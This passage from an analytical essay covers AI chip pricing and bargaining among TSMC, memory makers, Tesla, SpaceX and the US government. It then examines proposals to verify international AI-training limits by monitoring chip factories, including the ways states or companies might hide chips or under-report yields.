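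Nvidia's outside option would have to be worth more than $660,000 per wafer to explain the actual price, which is implausible because neither Samsung nor Intel could replace TSMC for this year's chips. The rule can therefore help predict which way a price is likely to move, but it doesn't predict the price itself well.

TSMC probably holds back on price because it expects to deal with the same customers for decades. It has long described its pricing as "strategic, not opportunistic". Customers have to choose a process years before production, and they would be slower to choose TSMC if they expected it to raise the price as soon as they had no alternative. Very high prices would also persuade more of them to fund a rival. If TSMC charged $348,000 a wafer, the money Nvidia would lose could fund several fabs at Intel.

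### Memory contracts and second suppliers

Memory makers have raised prices much faster than TSMC. Reuters reported in November 2025 that Samsung had increased some memory prices by up to 60% since September. SK hynix's operating margin rose from 47% to 58% between the third and fourth quarters of 2025, more than TSMC's gross margin rose in a year. Ordinary DRAM is a standard product that suppliers reprice often, so memory makers have less of a long-term customer relationship to protect.

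High-bandwidth memory (HBM) shows what can happen when both sides' options improve. In July 2025, Goldman Sachs expected HBM prices to fall in 2026, because Samsung was catching up and Nvidia would have more choice. Instead, by December, Samsung and SK hynix had reportedly raised their 2026 prices for HBM3E by nearly 20%. Nvidia had gained another supplier, but ordinary DRAM had become so profitable that memory makers could threaten to switch their wafers to it, and this seems to have mattered more. The last row of the table shows the same pattern.

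Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK hynix. The offers suggest that these buyers fear getting no memory at all, since a buyer that only wanted a lower price would not pay for a line. Prepayment protects SK hynix if demand collapses after it has built the line, but a customer that paid for the line would expect the first claim on its output, possibly at a price agreed years earlier. The customer can't take its money back once the line exists, so it needs a contract that guarantees a quantity of memory as well as a price.

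Having a second supplier can get customers better terms in other ways. In July 2025, Tesla signed a $16.5 billion contract for Samsung to make its AI6 chip in Taylor, Texas, at a fab for which Samsung had struggled to find customers. Musk said Samsung had agreed to let Tesla help make production more efficient, and that he would walk the production line himself. TSMC, which has many more customers than it can serve, is refusing similar involvement at Terafab. The simplest explanation is that Samsung needs Tesla's orders more than TSMC does.

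Most large buyers still use a second supplier of leading-edge logic more as a bargaining threat than as a source of chips. Several large buyers were reportedly evaluating Intel's 14A process in September, while TSMC's margins stayed near their highest level. The buyers' position will improve when one of them ships a major product made by another foundry.

### The US government as shareholder

The US government also takes part in these negotiations, partly as an owner. On 7 August 2025, Donald Trump called on Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over past investments in Chinese companies. Two weeks later, Intel agreed to sell the government 433 million new shares, just under 10% of the company, for $8.9 billion. The government paid with subsidies that the Biden administration had awarded to Intel but not yet handed over. Intel had expected to receive that money without giving up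 shares.

The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. It also got the right to buy another 5% at $20 a share, but only if Intel's ownership of its foundry business falls below 51%. Selling the foundry would therefore let the government dilute Intel's other shareholders. This makes Intel a little more likely to stay in the business, which helps every customer that uses Intel as an outside option in negotiations with TSMC.

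The stake also gives a conflict of interest to the government, which profits when chip designers choose Intel and also decides on tariffs and export licences for those designers. Nvidia agreed to invest $5 billion in Intel a month after the government did, but did not commit to using Intel's fabs. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said the administration had not been involved in the deal. A company that needs an export licence may think it wise to use Intel even if no official asks it to.

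### Tariffs, subsidies and a choice of states

With TSMC, the government has relied more on tariffs and public attention. *TSMC investiert 100 Milliarden Dollar in den USA* (trend.at, 2026) reports that Trump attended the groundbreaking for TSMC's fifth Arizona fab on 4 December and said that his tariffs rewarded companies for building in the United States. *TSMC to invest $100B more in US chip infrastructure* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Wei used the event to announce another $100 billion of US investment, though TSMC's official total has not changed. A large promise with no dates commits TSMC to little and may help it when officials decide who gets tariff exemptions, so construction contracts are better evidence of what Washington has won.

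On the October call, TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, said its overseas fabs would lower the company's gross margin by nearly 2 percentage points in 2026, and by 3 to 4 points in the next few years as more American fabs open. On 2026 revenue of about $176 billion, 2 points is about $3.5 billion and 4 points is about $7 billion. TSMC's customers may pay part of this, since its prices depend on where the chips are made.

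Companies also bargain with governments by saying they could build in another state. SpaceX wrote in its applications for Texas tax relief that Terafab could go to Arizona instead. TSMC, which is also considering more land in Arizona, has made a similar argument for a tax break on its possible Texas fab.

Texas law gives applicants a reason to say this. The state can cut a large factory's school taxes only if it finds that the tax cut is a compelling factor in a competitive choice of site. A company that admitted it would build in Texas anyway would not qualify. The statement about Arizona is therefore weak evidence that SpaceX had seriously considered moving.

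The threat has also become less believable. SpaceX now has an agreement with Grimes County and permits to build there, and it would lose months by starting again in another state. Texas also offered a $30 million grant, according to Zhang, less than 0.2% of the first phase's $16.8 billion cost. A grant that small is unlikely to have decided where the fab went, though the tax relief is worth more.

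Texas officials can't see how good a company's alternatives really are, so they may pay for a fab that would have come without a subsidy. But refusing to pay is risky, because a fab that goes to Arizona may stay there for decades. If Texas and Arizona agreed not to outbid each other, both could save money and the United States would probably get the same fabs.

### Power over who gets chips

A supplier can have power over price, over who gets its products, or over both. In the AI chip industry, these two kinds of power are separate. TSMC charges Nvidia a small fraction of what its wafers are worth to Nvidia, so more customers want wafers at that price than TSMC can supply. The less TSMC raises its prices, the more it decides for itself which customers go without.

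This power can leave customers waiting for chips or without a supplier. Tesla's AI5 is late partly because its design partner gave scarce TSMC capacity to more profitable orders. In December 2025, Micron announced that it would stop selling memory under its consumer brand, Crucial, to supply larger customers in faster-growing markets, such as data centres, which individual buyers could not outbid.

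On the October call, Wei said TSMC sends its own teams to check how American data centres are progressing and whether they have enough power. He described this as a way to judge demand before TSMC builds more fabs. The visits could also help TSMC find customers who have ordered chips they can't yet use.

A fab of its own could therefore be worth more to Tesla or SpaceX than the Nash example suggests. In that example, a company whose talks fail gets a somewhat worse deal elsewhere. In a severe shortage it may find no other supplier, and if it needs the chips to finish robots or satellites, it could lose far more than a few thousand dollars per wafer. Even an expensive fab with poor yields would then be a useful backup.

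No chip maker appears to have used its position to set its own conditions on how customers train or use AI. TSMC checks Chinese customers' designs and owners because US export law requires it to. Wei's visits to data centres concern power and construction, and there is no sign that TSMC asks which models will run there.

Chip makers have restricted other uses for commercial reasons. In late 2017, Nvidia changed the software licence for its GeForce gaming GPUs to forbid most use in data centres, where it sells more expensive chips. In 2021, it roughly halved the speed at which some new gaming GPUs could mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum, to leave more of them for gamers. Miners eventually got around the limit. Nvidia could try to add conditions on AI to its licences, but it would have trouble enforcing them against a customer that runs its own data centres.

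A foundry would find it harder to impose conditions, because it sees a chip's design but not the software that will run on it. It could still refuse to supply a developer, and it would lose less by refusing during a shortage. In the Nash example, the foundry earns 25 more per wafer from the deal than from its next-best buyer in normal times, but only 12.5 more during the shortage. It would lose more later, as other customers began to worry that they might also be refused and looked for another supplier. Governments might also object to a private company deciding who may develop AI. If Terafab succeeds, Musk's companies would make some of their own AI chips, and no outside foundry or chip designer could impose conditions on those chips.

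## Proposals to verify AI agreements by monitoring chip factories

No chip maker seems to have set rules for how its customers use AI, but governments could use the same chokepoints to do so. If the United States and China agreed to limit the training of advanced AI, each would want proof that the other was complying. Several researchers propose getting much of that proof by monitoring chip factories, though no government has adopted such a scheme. Unlike export controls, these schemes would count every chip, including those that are never exported.

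### From counting chips to limiting AI

Sastry and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, gave an early and detailed version of the argument, which has four steps:

1. Developing the most capable AI takes a very large number of specialised chips.
2. Only a few plants can make those chips.
3. Inspectors at those plants can therefore count new chips as they come off the line.
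4. If inspectors follow each chip to a known data centre, nobody can secretly gather enough of them to break a limit on training.

To support the first step, the paper notes that the computing power behind notable AI systems doubled about every six months from 2010 to 2023. Chip performance per dollar took at least two years to double, so developers made up the difference by spending more and buying more chips.

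Chips are also easier to control than the other ingredients of AI. Anyone can copy a published algorithm or dataset, but a chip can do only a limited amount of work, and whoever holds it can keep others from using it. Controls are more effective before a model is trained than afterwards, because a finished model can run on far fewer chips than it took to train.

The same paper suggests an international registry in which chip makers, sellers and resellers report every transfer, with a unique identifier on each chip. It also considers how inspectors could detect fabs secretly making unregistered "ghost chips", by putting instruments on the production machines or looking for undeclared purchases of materials.

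In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres. They argue that small data centres are hard to find, and that better distributed training methods could let many of them work together as one large one.

### What the 2025 draft agreement would require

The most detailed proposal is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a third of what DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared, monitored data centre. By the draft's measure,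 one B300 counts as nearly four H100s, so five would exceed the limit.

Article VI covers chip production, and Article V adds a notice period for transfers:

| Situation | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| A plant makes AI chips or their memory | Monitoring from fabrication, through testing, packaging and assembly, until installation in a declared data centre |
| Inspectors can't track a plant's output | The plant stops making AI chips until they can |
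| A monitored plant closes or changes its products | Inspectors oversee the process |
| One member sends AI chips to another | Normally allowed, with 14 days' notice |
| One member sends chip-making machines to another | Allowed only if the United States and China both agree |
| A member wants to send either to a non-member | Normally refused |
| Members build up excess production capacity | The Executive Council may cap annual output |

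A Coalition Technical Body would coordinate this work, and member states would do much of the monitoring. An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would sit above the Technical Body. The draft leaves the monitoring methods to an annex that has not yet been written.

The rules are stricter for chipmaking machines than for chips because AI chips are typically useful for only a few years, while a fab can keep making new chips. A state could join the agreement, build a chip industry and then leave. ASML would therefore need American and Chinese consent for every EUV machine it sent to Terafab or to TSMC's Arizona fabs.

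If one member suspected another of diverting chips, the accused state would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. The Council could then order a "challenge inspection", and the accused state would have to open the site within 24 hours. If the Council found a violation, it could order more monitoring, demand that the state surrender hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member could sabotage, seize or destroy hardware to stop the development of superintelligence.

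Challenge inspections need consensus in the Council, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of its own plants, and probably also a finding that it had broken the rules. The draft makes up for this by letting each country use its own intelligence services and act alone against a serious breach. Enforcement between the two countries that matter most would therefore depend more on spying and the threat of force than on inspectors.

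### Tracking new chips and keeping the supply chain concentrated

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) builds on the draft and compares eight such proposals. It divides the task into three problems: preventing misuse of monitored chips, bringing every new chip under monitoring, and finding chips that are already hidden.

Koopmanschap and Barten want inspectors to follow each new chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation. Governments would normally refuse transfers to anyone outside the system, and would halt production at any fab that inspectors couldn't track. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to work today because so few plants are involved that governments could, in the worst case, stop all production.

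Six of the eight proposals in their comparison call for tracking chip production, but only three include fab inspections. Koopmanschap and Barten don't cover who would run the monitoring system or how states should respond to a breach, and they warn that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems may arise before technical limits do.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes ways governments could become unable to restrain AI, even if they later wanted to. One way is for chip production to spread to more plants and countries, which would be hard to reverse. Barnett calls the concentrated supply chain "a governance asset that should be actively preserved" and argues that, at a minimum, governments should let chip-making machines go only to places likely to accept inspection later.

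These proposals are not fully independent of each other. Barnett helped write the 2025 draft and, like its other main authors, works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers superintelligence a threat to human survival. Koopmanschap and Barten take much of their system from that draft.

### Chips already sold

Inspectors counting new chips at factories would miss those that companies have already bought. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's data on 20.2 million AI chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them to an owner but matched only 15% of the total to specific data centres. Many of the 4.5 million without an identified owner probably have ordinary owners too, but on the order of a million could be unaccounted for.

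A hidden data centre with 100,000 H100s could exceed the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about three hours, and one with 10,000 could do so in just over a day. Satellites can usually find data centres of 10,000 H100s or more by their cooling equipment. In one test, an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts (roughly 10,000 H100s) and missed all the smaller ones. A data centre of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s might still escape notice if its owner actively hides it.

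Scher and colleagues agree that monitoring new chips is not enough, since the danger depends on the number of hidden chips rather than their share of the total. Under their draft, owners would have to register existing chips, and inspectors would check sales records, electricity use and whistleblower reports. The draft's timetable is inconsistent, though. Article V gives states 120 days to find and consolidate every group of chips above the limit, but according to an appendix, the smallest groups are expected to take two years.

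### China's separate supply chain

If China joined the agreement, its fabs would face the same monitoring as TSMC's. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that China has its own supply chain but still think inspectors could monitor existing production.

If China stayed out, its chip production would be a concern despite its small market share. Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 output, which may be too high, is equivalent to 55,000 times the largest group of chips that the draft would leave unmonitored.

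Barnett proposes restricting exports of chip-making machines. Like current export controls, these restrictions may keep production concentrated for several years but also help create a second supply chain that foreign governments can't inspect.

Chinese chips also show that inspectors' criteria for identifying AI chips could go out of date. Scher and colleagues suggest inspectors could recognise current AI chips partly by their large amount of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but Huawei's Ascend 950PR uses low-power DRAM instead.

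### Falling computing needs

Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI capability. Barnett cites estimates that the requirement falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. The time it takes to fall from the draft's upper limit of 10²⁴ operations to its lower limit of 10²² is:

years = log(100) ÷ log(yearly factor)

This gives a little over four years at a factor of 3, and just over one year at a factor of 60. By then, a model that would have been illegal to train when the agreement began could be small enough to train without approval.

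Sastry and colleagues reply that the leading developers will still need the most chips as long as making models larger keeps improving them. This is a good reason to expect that governments can keep monitoring the leaders. But monitoring the leaders won't keep everyone below a fixed level of danger, because other developers eventually reach that level with fewer chips. Specialised models may need little computing power from the start. Training the protein-folding model AlphaFold 2 took less than a tenth of the draft's upper limit on computing power.

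The draft would address this by restricting research into better algorithms, more efficient AI chips and better ways to make them. These restrictions would affect the chip industry far more than inspections would. TSMC would need permission to develop its next process for AI chips, and Terafab's research fab in Austin would be doing restricted work from its first day.

Monitoring new chips also does little about a dangerous model that already exists. Barnett notes that a model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run, and that no one can prove to another country that every copy is gone. In August 2025, the draft said that existing models were probably not capable enough to speed up the development of superintelligence much. That judgement is now more than a year old, and AI companies have since been racing to automate their research.

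### Hidden fabs and hidden yields

A secret leading-edge fab is unlikely because it would cost so much and depend on ASML's machines. Koopmanschap and Barten expect hidden fabs to become feasible only if much simpler chips become dangerous, and by then hidden data centres would be the harder problem.

It would be easier for a declared fab to make more chips than it reports. Suppose that 70% of the dies on each wafer work, but the fab tells inspectors that only 65% do. With 60 dies per wafer and 20,000 wafers a month, it could hide:

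60 × 0.05 × 20,000 = 60,000 dies a month

That is enough logic for 30,000 B300s. A 65% yield would not look suspicious, because it is within the normal range for advanced fabs. Checking purchases of materials, as Sastry and colleagues suggest, would not reveal the extra dies, since the fab would use the same number of wafers either way.

Inspectors would therefore need the test result for each die and would have to watch the fab destroy the rejects, because some faulty dies are still usable. The draft treats defective AI chips as working until inspectors certify their destruction, but it doesn't say whether that includes dies that are never packaged.

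### States that refuse inspectors

Barnett expects governments to resist inspections, especially of military data centres, but points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deeply distrusting each other. Leaders might accept similar inspections for AI if they thought the alternative was a race to catastrophe. Satellite images and supply records could cover some sites that inspectors can't enter.

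Taiwan raises a different problem, because most countries don't recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues note that Taiwan is outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but accepts international nuclear inspectors through an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. They suggest a similar arrangement for TSMC.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is weaker for fabs because Chinese inspectors at TSMC would see production methods that Chinese companies are trying to copy. Inspectors from neutral countries, or sealed instruments that report only how many wafers and dies pass through, would reduce the risk of copying. But inspectors who see less of the process would find it harder to check a claimed yield.

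### Inspecting one site or a whole supply chain

These proposals assume today's supply chain, in which inspectors would have to monitor TSMC's fabs and packaging plants, three memory makers and several testing companies, mostly in Asia. If Terafab made everything at one site in Texas, inspectors could follow a wafer there from the first layer to the finished package.

The closest precedent is the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range missiles. For 13 years, the treaty let each country keep inspectors at the gates of one of the other's former missile plants, the Americans at Votkinsk and the Soviets at Magna, Utah. The inspectors could weigh any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile and x-ray some of them. A chip factory would need much closer monitoring, because a person can carry several accelerators in a bag. Scher and colleagues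 also acknowledge that inspectors can't easily tell what a chip does from the outside.

The drawback of a single site is that inspectors lose independent records. In the hidden-yield example, the 30,000 extra B300s would need 240,000 stacks of HBM. Today those stacks come from other companies, so TSMC's production reports would not match the memory makers' sales. If one company made both the logic and the memory, it could understate both yields and keep its records consistent.

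Some outside records would remain, because Terafab would still have to buy a package substrate for each accelerator. If inspectors found that it had bought 30,000 more substrates than its reported output required, Terafab would have to explain the difference. It could claim that those packages had failed, so inspectors would also need to see the failed packages.

Scher and Thiergart point out that concentrating AI computing power reduces the number of governments that must join an agreement. If all the important plants were in Texas, the United States could admit inspectors without asking Taiwan or South Korea, but it could also shut them out by itself. With plants spread across several countries, as they are now, if one government expelled its inspectors, those elsewhere could still count parts, and the other governments could stop shipments.

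Under the draft agreement, a state that leaves must give up its AI chips and chip-making machines or make them unusable. A state with a complete factory at home would have the most reason to refuse, because it could keep making chips until it ran out of foreign materials and spare parts. A state with only logic fabs would soon run out of memory chips.

### When one owner makes the chips and trains the models

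SpaceX owns xAI, the developer of the Grok models, and runs its own data centres. If Terafab succeeds, the same group of companies could make AI chips, train models on them and own the buildings where this happens.

An AI developer with its own fab would have more reason to hide chips than a foundry has. If TSMC under-reported its output, it would need to find a customer willing to break the rules, and that customer would get most of the benefit. The developer could use the hidden chips itself, without a sale or delivery to another company that might expose it. Whistleblowers might also be easier to silence if they all worked for one employer in one country.

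Terafab's planned products would make this harder still. Some of its chips are for Tesla's cars and robots. These chips would leave the site in large numbers and mostly stay below the limit of 16 H100s, so inspectors would have to make sure that nobody was gathering them in a data centre. Other chips would go into orbit. The draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any large group of chips within 12 hours from an international airport, which would be impossible for chips on a satellite.

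Joint ownership would help honest inspectors in one way, because they could record each chip's identifier at packaging and check it again in the owner's data centre, with no distributors or resellers in between. If a chip went missing, only one company could be responsible. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant, and a site as large as Terafab could justify many more.

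### Why backup plants make monitoring harder

Having a second supplier for every step makes a stoppage much less likely, as in the earlier reliability example, but it also doubles the number of plants to monitor.

Suppose someone wants to build accelerators in secret and needs undeclared parts or work from all six steps. Each company has a 50% chance of a gap in its monitoring, and the cheater knows where the gaps are. If a separate company runs each step, the cheater needs a gap at every one. At an integrated site, one gap is enough because the owner can falsify all six sets of records together.

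| Arrangement | Chance that the cheater can succeed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Six separate single-source sites | 0.5⁶ | 1.6% |
| Two suppliers for every step, all on separate sites | (1 − 0.5²)⁶ | 18% |
| One integrated site | 0.5 | 50% |
| Two full integrated sites | 1 − 0.5² | 75% |

Backup suppliers make cheating about 11 times as likely to succeed, so resilience does conflict with monitoring. Even with backup suppliers, separate companies are still easier to monitor than one integrated site, because inspectors can check the companies' records against each other. The integrated site does better only if its inspectors can reduce the chance of a gap to below 18%, which a large permanent team might manage.

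The result depends on how many steps the cheater has to hide. If those steps are only logic, memory and packaging, the cheater's chance of success is 12.5% with single suppliers and 42% with backup suppliers, which is not far below the 50% at the integrated site. The example also assumes that inspectors have enough people to watch twelve plants as closely as six.

The draft's cap on production adds another conflict. After an accident, customers need spare capacity at other plants, but a country would use that same capacity to make chips quickly after leaving the agreement. Sealed stocks of dies and memory could be a compromise for short interruptions. Inspectors can watch a warehouse more easily than a working fab, and the International Atomic Energy Agency already relies on more than 23,000 seals and 1,400 cameras. But a government could break the seals, so the stocks would have to be small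 enough that seizing them gave it little advantage.

### Who would control the supply

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, describes computing power as "profoundly monopolized at key points in the supply chain". In that view, keeping the chain concentrated protects companies that already have too much power. Barnett also wants governments to limit small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and have them rent computing power instead, which would give the largest cloud companies more customers.

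Sastry and colleagues warn that central control over computing could help companies capture their regulators or help governments suppress dissent. Under the 2025 draft agreement, the United States and China would each have a veto, while most other members could only make recommendations or join discussions by invitation, and a country without a chip factory might never get the machines to build one.

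Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse. Without an agreement, they expect a private company to build superintelligence, which could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology. This is a strong reply for readers who share that expectation, but for those who think superintelligence is far off, or that several competing companies would build it, the draft gives two governments a great deal of power to protect against an uncertain danger.

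Counting chips for verification requires access to plants and records, but not a veto over who may buy the chips. Members could share the counts with every government in the agreement and require a wider vote before anyone halted a plant or refused a sale. The United States and China might be less willing to join on those terms. The draft gives them vetoes because no agreement would work without both countries.
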